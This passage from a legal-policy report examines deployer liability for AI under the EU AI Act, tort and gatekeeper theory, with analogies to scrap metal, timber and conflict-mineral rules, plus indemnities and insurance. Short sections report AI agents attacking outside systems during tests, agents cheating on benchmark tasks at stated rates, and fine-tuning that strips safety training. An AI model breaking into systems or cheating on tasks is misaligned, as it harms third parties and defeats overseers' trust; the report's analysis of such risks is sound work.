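The employer must also immediately report any serious incident, which the Act defines to include a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the employer's own figures show that the system discriminates against women, it may have to report itself, and it can't lawfully keep using the system while the vendor investigates. Breaches of Article 26 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

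Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are mostly exempt until someone changes their design significantly. An employer that bought its software in 2026 might therefore have no duties under Article 26 for years, although discrimination and data protection law already apply to it. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to delay redesigns, including ones that would make a system fairer.

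Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. It then takes on the developer's much heavier duties, which include risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment before use. A small firm could change a system's purpose in this way without noticing. If its personnel manager pastes 300 CVs into a general office chatbot and asks for the best ten, the firm has turned the chatbot into a high-risk recruitment tool. The chatbot's developer must then normally help by providing information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

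The Act treats changes to a general-purpose model separately. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies such a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few deployers will reach that threshold. Hacker and Holweg would combine a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk. They have a good case, because small changes can be dangerous. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from an OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Hacker and Holweg would also treat whoever becomes a provider by modifying a model as the manufacturer under EU product liability law.

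### When a developer skipped required safety work

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The duties bind the developer, and the Act does not forbid anyone to use a model whose developer ignored them, so a customer is not automatically in breach if its supplier skipped an evaluation.

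The omission could still matter in a negligence claim, because a reasonable deployer might not rely on a model that nobody had tested properly. But the claimant would have to link the omission to the harm. A developer's failure to check whether its model could help someone make a chemical weapon is a serious breach, but it would not explain why a CV-screening system built on the model marked down women. The link would be much closer if the developer had not tested whether its agents stay within their permissions, and a deployer's agent then broke into another company's network.

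The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can also require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Such a measure is addressed to the developer, but it would affect customers much as a model deletion order does. Customers that use the model over the internet could lose access to it or be given a weaker version, while those that had downloaded the weights would still have a working copy. In a recall, the developer would have to ask those customers to stop using it, because a recall is meant to take models out of use.

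Continuing to use a downloaded copy would be risky. Once the Commission has publicly found a model dangerous, a deployer could hardly argue that it had no reason to expect the kind of harm described in the finding. From December 2027, the finding may also oblige the deployer to suspend a high-risk use under Article 26. A restriction for an unrelated breach, such as poor documentation, would give the deployer much less reason to expect harm.

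### Public evidence of misbehaviour

Deployers have now had ample public warning that AI agents can attack outside systems. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while under test, and an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The Institute repeated its scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that newer models attacked less often.

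California's suit over the OpenAI attacks, filed on 16 November 2026, is against OpenAI, not its customers. The state alleges inadequate safeguards and misleading public statements about safety, as Blycha and colleagues report. Customers had no part in either. OpenAI was running its own agents in its own tests, so it was in effect both developer and deployer, and only OpenAI could have stopped the agents. The public statements may have misled customers too.

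The suit could still affect customers later, because if one of them gives a similar agent wide access to the internet and the agent attacks someone, the victim can cite the complaint and the press coverage as proof that the risk was well known. Blycha and colleagues think that published incidents already put deployers on notice, and they conclude that a responsible director could not approve such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to withdraw it. They would apply this even to agents that staff use without permission, because directors must take reasonable steps to find out what is happening in their company.

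General warnings like these are little help in choosing a model. Gray Swan, a security company, provided more specific evidence in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), published in early December. It ran AI agents through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated on their tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

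Figures like these are most relevant to whether a deployer was negligent in choosing a system. A deployer that picks one of the worst models for unsupervised work, when a far better one was available at a tolerable price, will have to explain why. It might have good reasons. The test scenarios may not resemble its own work, and cheating on a task is often not unlawful. A model that cheats when it writes code may still rank CVs well. The deployer could also have compensated by checking every output or denying the agent access to anything important. But it would need to show that it had considered the matter, and a deployer that had never looked at any test results would be in much the same position as Rite Aid.

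A good score gives a deployer only limited protection. Even the best model cheated about once in every 125 runs, so its deployer knows that failures will happen and must plan for them. Scores also go out of date as developers replace their models, and a deployer that checked them only at signing may miss a decline.

Published failure rates matter less under rules that require more than constructive knowledge. Accessory liability usually requires the deployer to know that the system will commit a particular wrong against a particular person. Knowing that a model cheats in half of its test runs does not meet that requirement, and it does not show intent either. The rates are hardly relevant to disparate impact claims, because the employer is liable for an unjustified gap between men and women whatever it knew.

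Many deployers can't use such figures until they know which model they have. The employer should ask the CV-screening vendor for the model's name and version and for notice of any change. If the vendor refuses, the employer can't rely on published results, and its own tests of the rankings are the only evidence that it took care.

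## Does making deployers liable lead to more care over safety?

A vendor that refuses to name the model inside its CV-screening system will probably keep refusing unless it loses customers. Supporters of deployer liability expect it to make customers leave such vendors. An employer that may have to pay for its supplier's wrongs has a reason to ask questions and to buy elsewhere if the answers are poor. Developers that lose enough sales then have a reason to train and test their models more carefully. This argument can fail if the employer finds it cheaper to accept the risk or avoid learning about it, if the answers are uninformative, or if the developer has plenty of customers who never ask.

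### The case for liability beyond the wrongdoer

The usual way to deter a wrong is to punish whoever commits it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should also penalise people who could stop a wrong by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions for this "gatekeeper liability". Deployers of AI meet them only in part:

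- *Practicable penalties cannot deter serious misconduct.* Authors obtained $1.5 billion from Anthropic, so they can reach a large American developer. They may be unable to reach one that is nearly insolvent or is based in a country whose courts will not help.
- *Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to act.* An employer already wants a system that ranks applicants well, but it loses nothing if the developer pirated novels.
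- *Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has.* A company cannot easily sell shares without an accountant's signature, whereas a developer can do without any one customer.
- *Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost.* For deployers, this depends on what a check costs and how much it finds.

Kraakman also distinguished "bouncers", who turn away people with simple, visible faults, from "chaperones", who supervise a client through a long relationship. An ordinary deployer can act only as a bouncer against systems that were built unlawfully, because the building is finished before the deployer becomes a customer. It is better placed to chaperone a system's behaviour, because it sees the output every day.

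A separate argument for widening liability is that some wrongdoers cannot pay for the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models a company that spends x on care and has a probability p(x) of causing a loss h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. But a company whose assets y are smaller than h can lose only y, so it takes too little care. For example, a company with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

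Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer could halve a 1% chance of causing £1 billion of harm by spending £2 million on tests. The tests are worthwhile because they reduce the expected harm by £5 million. But if the developer is strictly liable and has only £300 million to lose, the tests reduce its own expected loss by just £1.5 million, so it skips them. Under a negligence rule, it would run the tests, because a developer that has taken proper care owes nothing and the tests would therefore reduce its expected loss by £3 million. If it had only £100 million, it would skip them under either rule.

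Shavell suggested several remedies, including compulsory insurance, direct safety regulation and liability for other parties connected with the wrongdoer. He expected making those parties liable to reduce risk only to the extent that they have assets at stake and can control what the wrongdoer does. A bank that commissions a model and supervises the developer's work may meet both conditions. The employer has assets but no control over how its vendor's model is trained.

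Without deployer liability, companies might also hand risky work to suppliers with little money. *Liability and organizational choice* describes this strategy but adds in its abstract that nearly insolvent suppliers take the wrong amount of care, which can create more liability than the strategy avoids.

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied products whose users can harm strangers, as when a lawnmower throws a stone into a neighbour's eye. In their model, users alone should be liable if they can afford to pay for the harm. Users then take care, pay extra for safer products and buy only if the benefit exceeds the harm. If users can't pay in full, the manufacturer should normally cover the shortfall. Most hospitals and banks can pay for the harm that their AI systems usually do, so on this reasoning victims should sue the hospital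 or bank rather than the developer, and developers would compete to sell safe systems.

Making manufacturers pay for the harm their buyers cause can also drive away harmless users. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of its buyers, 99% cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. A manufacturer that must pay for the harm has to charge $13 to cover production and the average harm of $3 per buyer, so the harmless buyers leave. The price then rises to $310, and only the dangerous buyers remain. A developer that can't tell a careful clinic from a reckless lender could face a similar problem.

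The model assumes, however, that buyers can see exactly how safe a product is and that manufacturers can't observe how customers use it. With AI, the reverse is often closer to the truth. The developer knows how it trained the system and may be able to log every request, while the deployer sees only the answers. The model also deals with harm that occurs during use, whereas refusing to buy an AI system can't undo copying that has already happened.

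Deployer liability must also do better than the alternatives. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to wrongdoers' own liability deters misconduct more cost-effectively than other regimes. That is hard to show for deployer liability when victims can sue a solvent developer.

### When a check pays for itself

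The cost of checking matters as much as the size of the penalty. In an invented example, an employer can check an AI system and its developer for £20,000. One system in ten is unlawfully built, and the check detects 60% of those. If the employer learns of a problem, it can switch to a lawful system at no cost. Each check therefore has a 6% chance of leading the employer to avoid an unlawfully built system.

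Let L be the employer's expected liability from using an unlawfully built system, including damages, fines and legal fees, and allowing for the chance that nobody sues. If L doesn't depend on whether the employer checked, checking pays when:

0.10 × 0.60 × L > £20,000, or L > about £333,000

This is a high threshold for an ordinary customer. If only one in twenty users of bad systems faced a claim, the average claim would have to cost about £6.7 million before checking saved money. An employer facing smaller claims would spend less by skipping the check and paying the occasional claim.

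The employer's choice also depends on what it must know to be liable. The table uses an L of £500,000.

| Rule | Expected cost without a check | Expected cost with a check | Checking pays if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | £0 | £20,000 | No amount |
| Constructive knowledge, covering what the check would have found | £30,000 | £20,000 | £333,000 |
| Strict liability | £50,000 | £40,000 | £333,000 |

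Checking becomes worthwhile for an employer at the same threshold under strict liability and constructive knowledge, because a check helps only with the bad systems it detects. But under strict liability, a careful employer still expects to pay £20,000 for bad systems that the check misses. This extra cost doesn't improve its checks, though it helps to compensate victims and may lead the employer to use fewer risky systems.

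A court could apply constructive knowledge more strictly by holding an employer that skipped the check liable for every bad system, even those the check would have missed. The threshold would then fall to £200,000, because checking would remove all of the employer's risk of liability instead of 60% of it. Shavell's companies had a stronger incentive under negligence for the same reason. A more lenient court may decide that no reasonable small firm paying £3,000 a year for software would spend £20,000 investigating it.

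### The incentive to stay ignorant

If only actual knowledge creates liability, the employer saves £20,000 by not checking, however large L is. It saves more if switching is expensive. If switching costs £200,000, a 6% chance that a check leads to a switch adds £12,000 to the expected cost of checking. The rule on wilful blindness doesn't apply to an employer that never investigates any supplier and so never forms a suspicion.

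Two early internet cases show how a rule can penalise checking. In 1991, a court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for an allegedly defamatory newsletter in one of its libraries, because it was a passive distributor, like a bookseller, and had no reason to know what the newsletter contained. In 1995, another court treated CompuServe's competitor Prodigy as a publisher, which carried much heavier responsibility, because Prodigy screened its message boards to keep them suitable for families. As Zittrain recounts, the court accepted that Prodigy might want to become more passive to avoid liability in future. Congress overrode the ruling in 1996.

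A deployer could face Prodigy's problem if its own audit reports became the best evidence against it. A lawyer might then advise it not to question developers in writing. A constructive knowledge standard reduces the incentive to avoid finding out, and strict liability removes it.

### A thousand checks or one audit

Deployers' checks make developers more careful only if enough deployers run them. Suppose a developer saves £30 million by using pirated data and earns £100,000 in profit from each of 1,000 customers. If every customer runs a check with a 60% chance of exposing the piracy, the developer can expect to lose £60 million of that profit and would do better to buy licences. If only a fifth of customers check, it can expect to lose £12 million, and piracy is still profitable. More than half of the customers must check before piracy becomes unprofitable.

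Separate checks are also wasteful. If all 1,000 customers pay £20,000 each, they spend £20 million in total, mostly on asking the same developer the same questions. A shared £1 million audit would cost each of them £1,000. Even if the audit found no more than a separate check, it would be worth paying for once L exceeded about £17,000. If L were £100,000, for example, every customer would gain from the shared audit, though none would pay for its own check.

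An auditor with access to the developer's records could also find problems that a questionnaire would miss. But any mistake the auditor makes would affect all 1,000 customers. If three customers checked independently, each with a 60% chance of finding a problem, all three would miss it only 6.4% of the time. In practice, customers who send the developer similar questionnaires will get similar answers, so their checks are far from independent.

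Liability alone may not produce the shared audit, because each customer would prefer the others to pay for it. A trade association could collect the money, or a legislature could require the developer to pay. The developer would probably pass some of the cost on to customers through its prices, but it would pay for one audit instead of answering a thousand enquiries.

### Scrap metal dealers

Britain's scrap metal rules offer some of the best evidence that duties on buyers can reduce wrongdoing by suppliers. When copper prices rose sharply after 2009, thieves in England and Wales stole more railway cable, power lines and church roofs, which they could sell to dealers for cash. From January 2012, police introduced Operation Tornado region by region. Participating dealers asked for identification from anyone selling for cash and kept copies for a year. Parliament banned cash purchases that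 December, and from October 2013 the Scrap Metal Dealers Act required every dealer to hold a licence, verify sellers' names and addresses, and keep records.

The Home Office's *Scrap Metal Dealers Act 2013 Post Implementation Review* (2022) reports that recorded metal thefts fell from 62,075 in the year to March 2013 to 15,947 in the year to March 2020. The new rules can't explain all of this 74% fall, because metal prices had already dropped from their 2011 peak.

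*An evaluation of government/law enforcement interventions aimed at reducing metal theft* (Morgan, Hoare and Byron, 2015) used the staggered start of Operation Tornado to separate the effect of the rules from that of prices. It relied mainly on data about thefts from electricity and telecommunications networks, which made up about 6% of metal thefts but roughly a quarter of their cost. Average thefts per region fell from 47.04 a month before the measures to 23.70 afterwards. After allowing for copper prices and trends in other theft, the study attributed a fall of around 30% to the measures.

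*Prices, Policing and Policy* (Kirchmaier, Machin and colleagues, 2018) reached a similar figure with different data. It compared 33 police areas that joined Operation Tornado by June 2012 with ten that joined in September. Thefts recorded by the railway police fell by about 35% in the early areas relative to the others. After the 2013 Act, scrap dealers' turnover also fell compared with that of pawnshops and other waste businesses. The fall in turnover is consistent with a smaller market for stolen metal, though the cost of complying might explain some of it.

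The gains were not complete or permanent. Metal theft rose in Scotland, which did not adopt the measures at the time, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that some thieves moved north. The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Metal, Stone and Heritage Crime later reported that thieves stole more than 27,000 catalytic converters in 2022, and that metal theft cost the economy nearly half a billion pounds in a year. The Home Office still judged the Act worthwhile, estimating ten-year benefits of £775 million for telecoms and utility companies alone, against net costs of £411 million.

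Dealers had to ask every seller of copper for identification, whether or not they were suspicious, so staying ignorant no longer protected them. They did not have to work out whether a particular coil was stolen. A thief also had few other places to sell, whereas an AI developer that loses a cautious customer can usually find another.

### Illegal timber

The United States chose a broader rule for timber. In 2008 Congress amended the Lacey Act, a wildlife law, to ban the import and interstate trade of products containing illegally obtained wood. The authorities can seize such wood even from an innocent buyer. Criminal penalties depend on whether the buyer knew the wood was illegal or, with due care, should have known.

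Mongabay's *High pressure* (2015) describes how Jeffrey Prestemon, a research forester, studied the effect using monthly import figures starting in 1989 for lumber and 1996 for hardwood plywood. He told Wood Based Panels International that prices of imports from some suspected source countries rose by about 30% or 40%, and quantities fell by twice as much. A slump in American demand would normally have pushed prices down, so the rise suggests that exporters were supplying less.

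Mongabay's *Illegal wood imports to US are way down* (2015) reports that illegal wood imports fell by 32% to 44% after the Lacey Act amendments, but it is uncertain how much of the fall the law caused. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) attributes most of the reduction it describes to changes in where China, a major wood processor, bought its timber, and estimates that $2.8 billion of illegal imports remained in 2013. Researchers at Chatham House, a London policy institute, called the Act's effect uncertain, according to Wood Floor Business' *Lacey Act impact on illegal imports to US uncertain, say researchers*.

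Prestemon also warned that illegal producers might have sent their timber elsewhere, as Science 2.0's *Lacey Act 2008 illegal logging law signed by Bush has worked* reports. American buyers would then be buying less illegal timber without saving many trees. Similarly, if European deployers refused an unlawfully built model, its developer could sell it in countries where buyers didn't ask how it was trained.

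Prosecutions over illegally logged wood were rare, partly because proof of illegal origin was hard to get. The flooring retailer Lumber Liquidators pleaded guilty in 2015 and agreed to pay more than $13 million, but only after a campaign group had investigated its links to illegally logged Russian wood. In the invented example, a low chance of being sued reduces L in the same way.

The EU Timber Regulation of 2010 requires whoever first places timber on the EU market to gather information about where it came from, assess the risk that it is illegal and reduce any significant risk. Later traders mainly have to record whom they bought from and sold to. One check can therefore serve a chain of buyers, as a shared audit can. Zhang, in *Timber trade and legality*, judged that American and EU measures discouraged illegal imports, but asked whether they were pushing illegal timber towards countries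 that had not acted. Zhang wrote before there was any case law under the Regulation, so that judgement is weak evidence of how well the Regulation works when authorities enforce it.

### Minerals from Congo

Armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo profit from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. A 2012 rule by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, requires certain companies to report their use of these minerals from Congo or neighbouring countries (JURIST, *US congressional watchdog finds conflict minerals disclosure rule not reducing violence*, 2024). The companies must make reasonable enquiries about the minerals' origin and sometimes investigate the supply chain, but the rule doesn't forbid them to buy the minerals.

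The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2015) that most companies could not determine the source of their minerals in their first disclosures. In 2023, about 63% reached a preliminary conclusion about origin. Of those that then had to investigate further, an estimated 62% still could not determine the source, according to the GAO.

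GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) concluded that peace and security in Congo had not improved with the US conflict minerals rule. It found no empirical evidence that the rule had reduced violence, and it linked the rule to a spread of violence around small, informal gold mines. One possible reason, reported in *US conflict minerals law not reducing war in Congo, GAO says*, is that armed groups increasingly fought over gold because it is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other minerals.

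Buyers may also have harmed miners by leaving the region. The GAO cited a 2023 academic study suggesting that companies' changes reduced miners' income and gave them more reason to join armed groups (International Trade Today, *GAO Report Conflict Minerals Law Hasn't Worked as Intended*, 2024).

These effects remain disputed because many other things drive the conflict. Experts and industry representatives told the GAO that the rule had improved the tracking of minerals and raised awareness of how the trade can fund violence. But better tracking doesn't necessarily reduce the violence. A deployer could likewise keep excellent records on its suppliers without developers changing how they work.

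### Why a model's origin is harder to check

A deployer depends largely on the developer's records to find out whether a model was trained on pirated copies. A scrap dealer can look at a driving licence, and a laboratory can sometimes identify the species or region of a piece of wood, but a deployer that opens a model's weights sees only numbers. It may be able to make the model reproduce a passage from a book, but that doesn't show whether the developer's copy was pirated, and a model that reproduces nothing may still have learned from a pirate library. The 60% detection rate in the example is therefore probably optimistic for a customer that can only send questions.

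A fairly small number of developers train the large models on which most AI products depend, whereas minerals and timber come from many scattered mines and forests. A regulator or shared auditor could examine those developers directly, which weakens the case for making every customer investigate them.

A deployer can detect and stop unlawful behaviour much more easily than unlawful training, because it can test the system's output without the vendor's help. Making deployers liable for what a system does is therefore more likely to improve safety than making them liable for how someone else trained it.

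A legal duty may change little if deployers can decide whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias each year and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 had broken it. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above the 80% threshold commonly used to flag disparate impact, perhaps because employers with worse results had decided that the law didn't apply to them.

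The New York study measured whether employers published audits, not whether hiring became fairer. The EU AI Act's main duties for deployers of high-risk systems could provide better evidence once they apply. Until then, the case for deployer liability rests mostly on theory and on evidence from industries where buyers can learn more about what they are buying than AI deployers can. Research on excluding unlawfully obtained evidence from trials provides no firmer basis for predicting how developers will respond.

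### Objections to deployer liability

A common worry is that deployers will buy paperwork instead of safety. A company that wants protection from lawsuits may prefer an auditor who asks easy questions. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) criticises public enforcers for treating corporate wrongdoers leniently because they relied on outside experts. It proposes giving credit for such advice only if the experts face a meaningful threat of liability or at least have to be transparent about their work. Applied to AI, this would mean that an auditor who carelessly approved a model could be sued too. Audits would become more expensive, but an audit that nobody could fail would be little evidence of safety. Courts could also give more weight to tests of a system's behaviour, which are harder to pass with paperwork alone.

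Small buyers have little leverage over large developers. A dental practice with twelve staff can't persuade one to open its records or rewrite its contract, even by threatening to leave. The practice can still choose another product, but only if it can tell which products are better. Lawmakers could therefore place the heavier duties on large deployers and on vendors that build products for many customers. *The New Gatekeepers* shows that American regulators already do something similar in other industries, by making firms reserve a contractual right to inspect their business partners and act against those that break the rules. But the article warns that a badly designed scheme would give such firms broad power without accountability.

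Large developers might gain from deployer liability even if their conduct were no better. They can afford lawyers, audits and records, and a nervous buyer may choose a well-known developer because it has the money to pay claims. Buyers who left Congo altogether took a similar shortcut. A small developer with carefully licensed data could lose sales because it can't afford to prove how careful it was. A shared audit would help small developers prove their record if they paid less for it. However, some preference for developers with money is reasonable, because victims can recover more from them.

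Checks also delay useful systems. If a scan-reading tool would save a hospital £400,000 a year, a three-month delay costs it £100,000, five times the price of the check in the example. The delay may harm patients more than the hospital if the tool finds tumours that doctors miss. The hospital could shorten the delay by relying on an existing audit or by starting with a supervised trial. A long investigation would be hard to justify for a low-risk tool that sorts invoices. But a delay that reveals a dangerous fault may be worthwhile, so the loss from waiting is a stronger reason to keep checks quick and proportionate than to skip them.

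Finally, a developer's indemnity can remove the deployer's reason to check. If the developer promises to cover 90% of the employer's liability, a £20,000 check is worth its cost to the employer only if L exceeds about £3.3 million. This needn't harm safety, because the indemnity returns most of the cost to the developer, which knows how it trained the model and can change how it trains the next one. But a developer with £5 million can't honour promises worth £50 million, and by Shavell's reasoning it has little to lose by making them. A deployer that relies on an indemnity should therefore check whether the developer could pay, which is usually much easier than finding out where the training data came from.

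## What checks should count as enough, and who should bear the loss?

Deployers can find out more about a model's origins than they could two years ago, but most of the information still comes from the developer. A rule that makes deployers check their suppliers should require only checks that can reveal a problem. It also has to settle who bears the loss when a careful deployer finds nothing wrong but the system turns out to be unlawful.

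### What a deployer can find out

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template of July 2025, a developer must name the large public datasets it used and list the top 10% of the website domains it scraped, ranked by how much it took from each. Small developers can list fewer domains. Even one entry can alert a deployer to a problem. Books3, for example, is a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, so a deployer that sees it listed has reason to question the developer. But developers need not list individual works, and the officials who enforce the duty do not check the data work by work. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

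Developers can also sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Those that sign its copyright chapter promise not to get round paywalls or crawl known piracy sites. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign.

Signing the code doesn't prove that a developer has kept its promises, some of which are vague. Commitment 8 requires developers of the most powerful models to assign four kinds of responsibility for serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on this measure because it needs the most clarification, and offers developers a detailed checklist. The paper came out fifteen months after the code, so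 developers may have understood the commitment quite differently from one another when they signed.

Leading developers usually publish a safety report with each major model, and California has required the largest ones to do so since January 2026. These reports concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so an employer can learn little from them about whether a model ranks women fairly. Outside tests are more independent, and published failure rates can help a deployer choose between models. But these tests measure a model's behaviour, so they don't show how its developer obtained the training data.

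Court judgments and regulators' decisions are the most reliable evidence that an AI system was built unlawfully, and a deployer can look them up in an afternoon. But there are few of them, because cases take years and many settle, so finding no ruling against a developer is only weak evidence that it built its system lawfully.

A deployer can also ask for a warranty, which is a contractual promise that a fact is true. A developer that warrants that it obtained its training data lawfully may have to pay damages if it did not, so a warranty protects the deployer more than a reply to a questionnaire does. Standard contracts rarely include one. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* supply its models "as is" and disclaim any warranty that they do not infringe other people's rights. A large customer might negotiate better terms.

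Even a deployer that reads everything available usually cannot find out how the developer got particular files, whether the developer trained on another company's model, or what the developer's staff knew at the time. It may not even know which model it is using. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models with another House committee, points out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

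Williams and colleagues warn that companies that modify models may lack the access and information they need to identify the resulting risks. A customer that uses a finished product knows even less. Article 53 generally entitles the CV-screening vendor, which builds on the model, to technical documentation from the model's developer, but gives the employer no such right. The employer may therefore learn most by asking the vendor what it has requested and received from the developer.

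### What the developers' indemnities cover

Many deployers rely on an indemnity instead of investigating. Microsoft announced one for its Copilot products in September 2023, and IBM and Google soon made similar promises, as Mondaq's *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI Created Content* recounts. OpenAI followed that November, and its *Service terms* (2026) now set out detailed conditions.

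| Developer and date of terms | Claims about output | Claims about training data | Main conditions and exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Yes | Yes, expressly | Only paid use. Excludes the customer's own changes, combinations with other technology, and uses the customer should know are infringing |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Yes | Yes, in its business terms of late 2023 | Excludes output the customer should have known was likely to infringe, customers who ignored safety filters, and test versions of products |
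| Google, October 2023 announcement | Yes | Yes, expressly | Excludes output that the customer intentionally used to infringe |
| Microsoft, September 2023 announcement | Yes | Not mentioned separately | The customer must use the built-in filters |

Microsoft and Google may have changed their terms since 2023, so customers should read their own contracts. A business that downloads free model weights usually gets no indemnity, because common open licences such as Apache and MIT exclude warranties and leave the risk with the user.

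These indemnities cover intellectual property claims, so they would not help an employer sued for discrimination, a clinic fined for mishandling medical records, or a company whose agent broke into someone else's network. OpenAI makes customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf and for supervising them appropriately. Anthropic limits its liability for most other losses to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a customer paid £40,000 in that period and lost £500,000 through Anthropic's breach of contract, it could recover at most 8% of its loss.

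Anthropic's indemnity covers its customer, here the vendor, and that customer's staff and successors, but not businesses that buy the vendor's product, such as the employer. The employer therefore needs a separate indemnity from the vendor, which may have far less money than Anthropic. The vendor's own protection is also incomplete, because its product combines the model with other software and Anthropic excludes claims that arise from the combination. That exclusion applies only to the extent that a claim arises from the combination, so a claim solely about the model's training data should still be covered.

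An indemnity could also become doubtful just when a deployer needs it. If a court rules that a developer's training infringed copyright, the developer might argue that every customer should now know that using the model violates other people's rights, so the exclusion for knowing infringement applies. The deployer would have the better argument, because an indemnity that expressly covers training data would be nearly worthless if it ended with the first successful claim. The deployer should still ask the developer to confirm in writing that the indemnity continues.

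### Insurance

Insurance can cover some of the losses that indemnities leave out, but insurers disagree about whether to offer it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Other companies sell policies specifically for AI risks. Munich Re has insured companies against poorly performing AI since 2018, and Armilla began offering AI liability cover through the Lloyd's market in 2025.

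The Law Commission warns that legal uncertainty can make insurance hard to get. Projects may then never start, and if an uninsured project harms people, they may go without help or depend on public money. A policy that doesn't mention AI may or may not cover it, so a deployer should ask its broker in writing whether its existing policies do.

Insurance also gives British deployers a reason to look into their suppliers. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business buying cover must disclose the important facts that it knows or would discover through a reasonable search. If the head of personnel reads about the pirated books and the employer says nothing at the next renewal, the insurer might later reduce or refuse a payment. An employer that stayed ignorant to avoid liability for its supplier's wrongs could lose its insurance.

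### When the developer is out of reach

Indemnities and claims for damages are worth little if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the reach of the courts. Some laws deal with this by making another company in the supply chain liable instead.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, does this for physical injury and some other kinds of damage. It covers products that companies place on the EU market or first use there after 8 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. Victims must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

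If the maker is based outside the EU, victims can also claim from the importer or from the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If they can't identify any responsible company in the EU, they can ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do either within a month becomes liable itself. A software reseller therefore needs to know who its supplier is.

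This list does not include ordinary deployers. A hospital that licenses a tool for reading scans and uses it on its own patients doesn't supply the tool to anybody, so it is neither an importer nor a distributor. But the hospital counts as the maker if it develops a product for its own use, puts its name on a product in a way that presents the hospital as the maker, or substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it into service. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand. The company would be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent lost.

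The maker of a finished product is also liable for defective components it built in. This matters when a vendor uses a free model, because the Directive exempts open-source software that its developer supplied outside any commercial activity. The vendor may then be the only company the victim can sue. The vendor's contracts can't reduce what it owes the victim, though they can divide the loss between companies.

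The Directive would do little for most people wronged by the CV-screening system. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of personal data files. An applicant rejected because of her sex will usually have suffered none of these. Authors whose work was pirated for training gain nothing either, because a product is defective only if it is not safe enough, and pirated training data doesn't make software unsafe.

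The court presumes that a product was defective if it breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, or if the defendant fails to hand over relevant evidence. The court can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

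EU countries must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, but five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not yet put its bill before parliament. Until a country passes its law, a victim there generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company.

The Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped victims who must prove fault, including in claims against deployers. Its withdrawal leaves claims for discrimination and financial loss largely to other EU and national rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act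 was enough.

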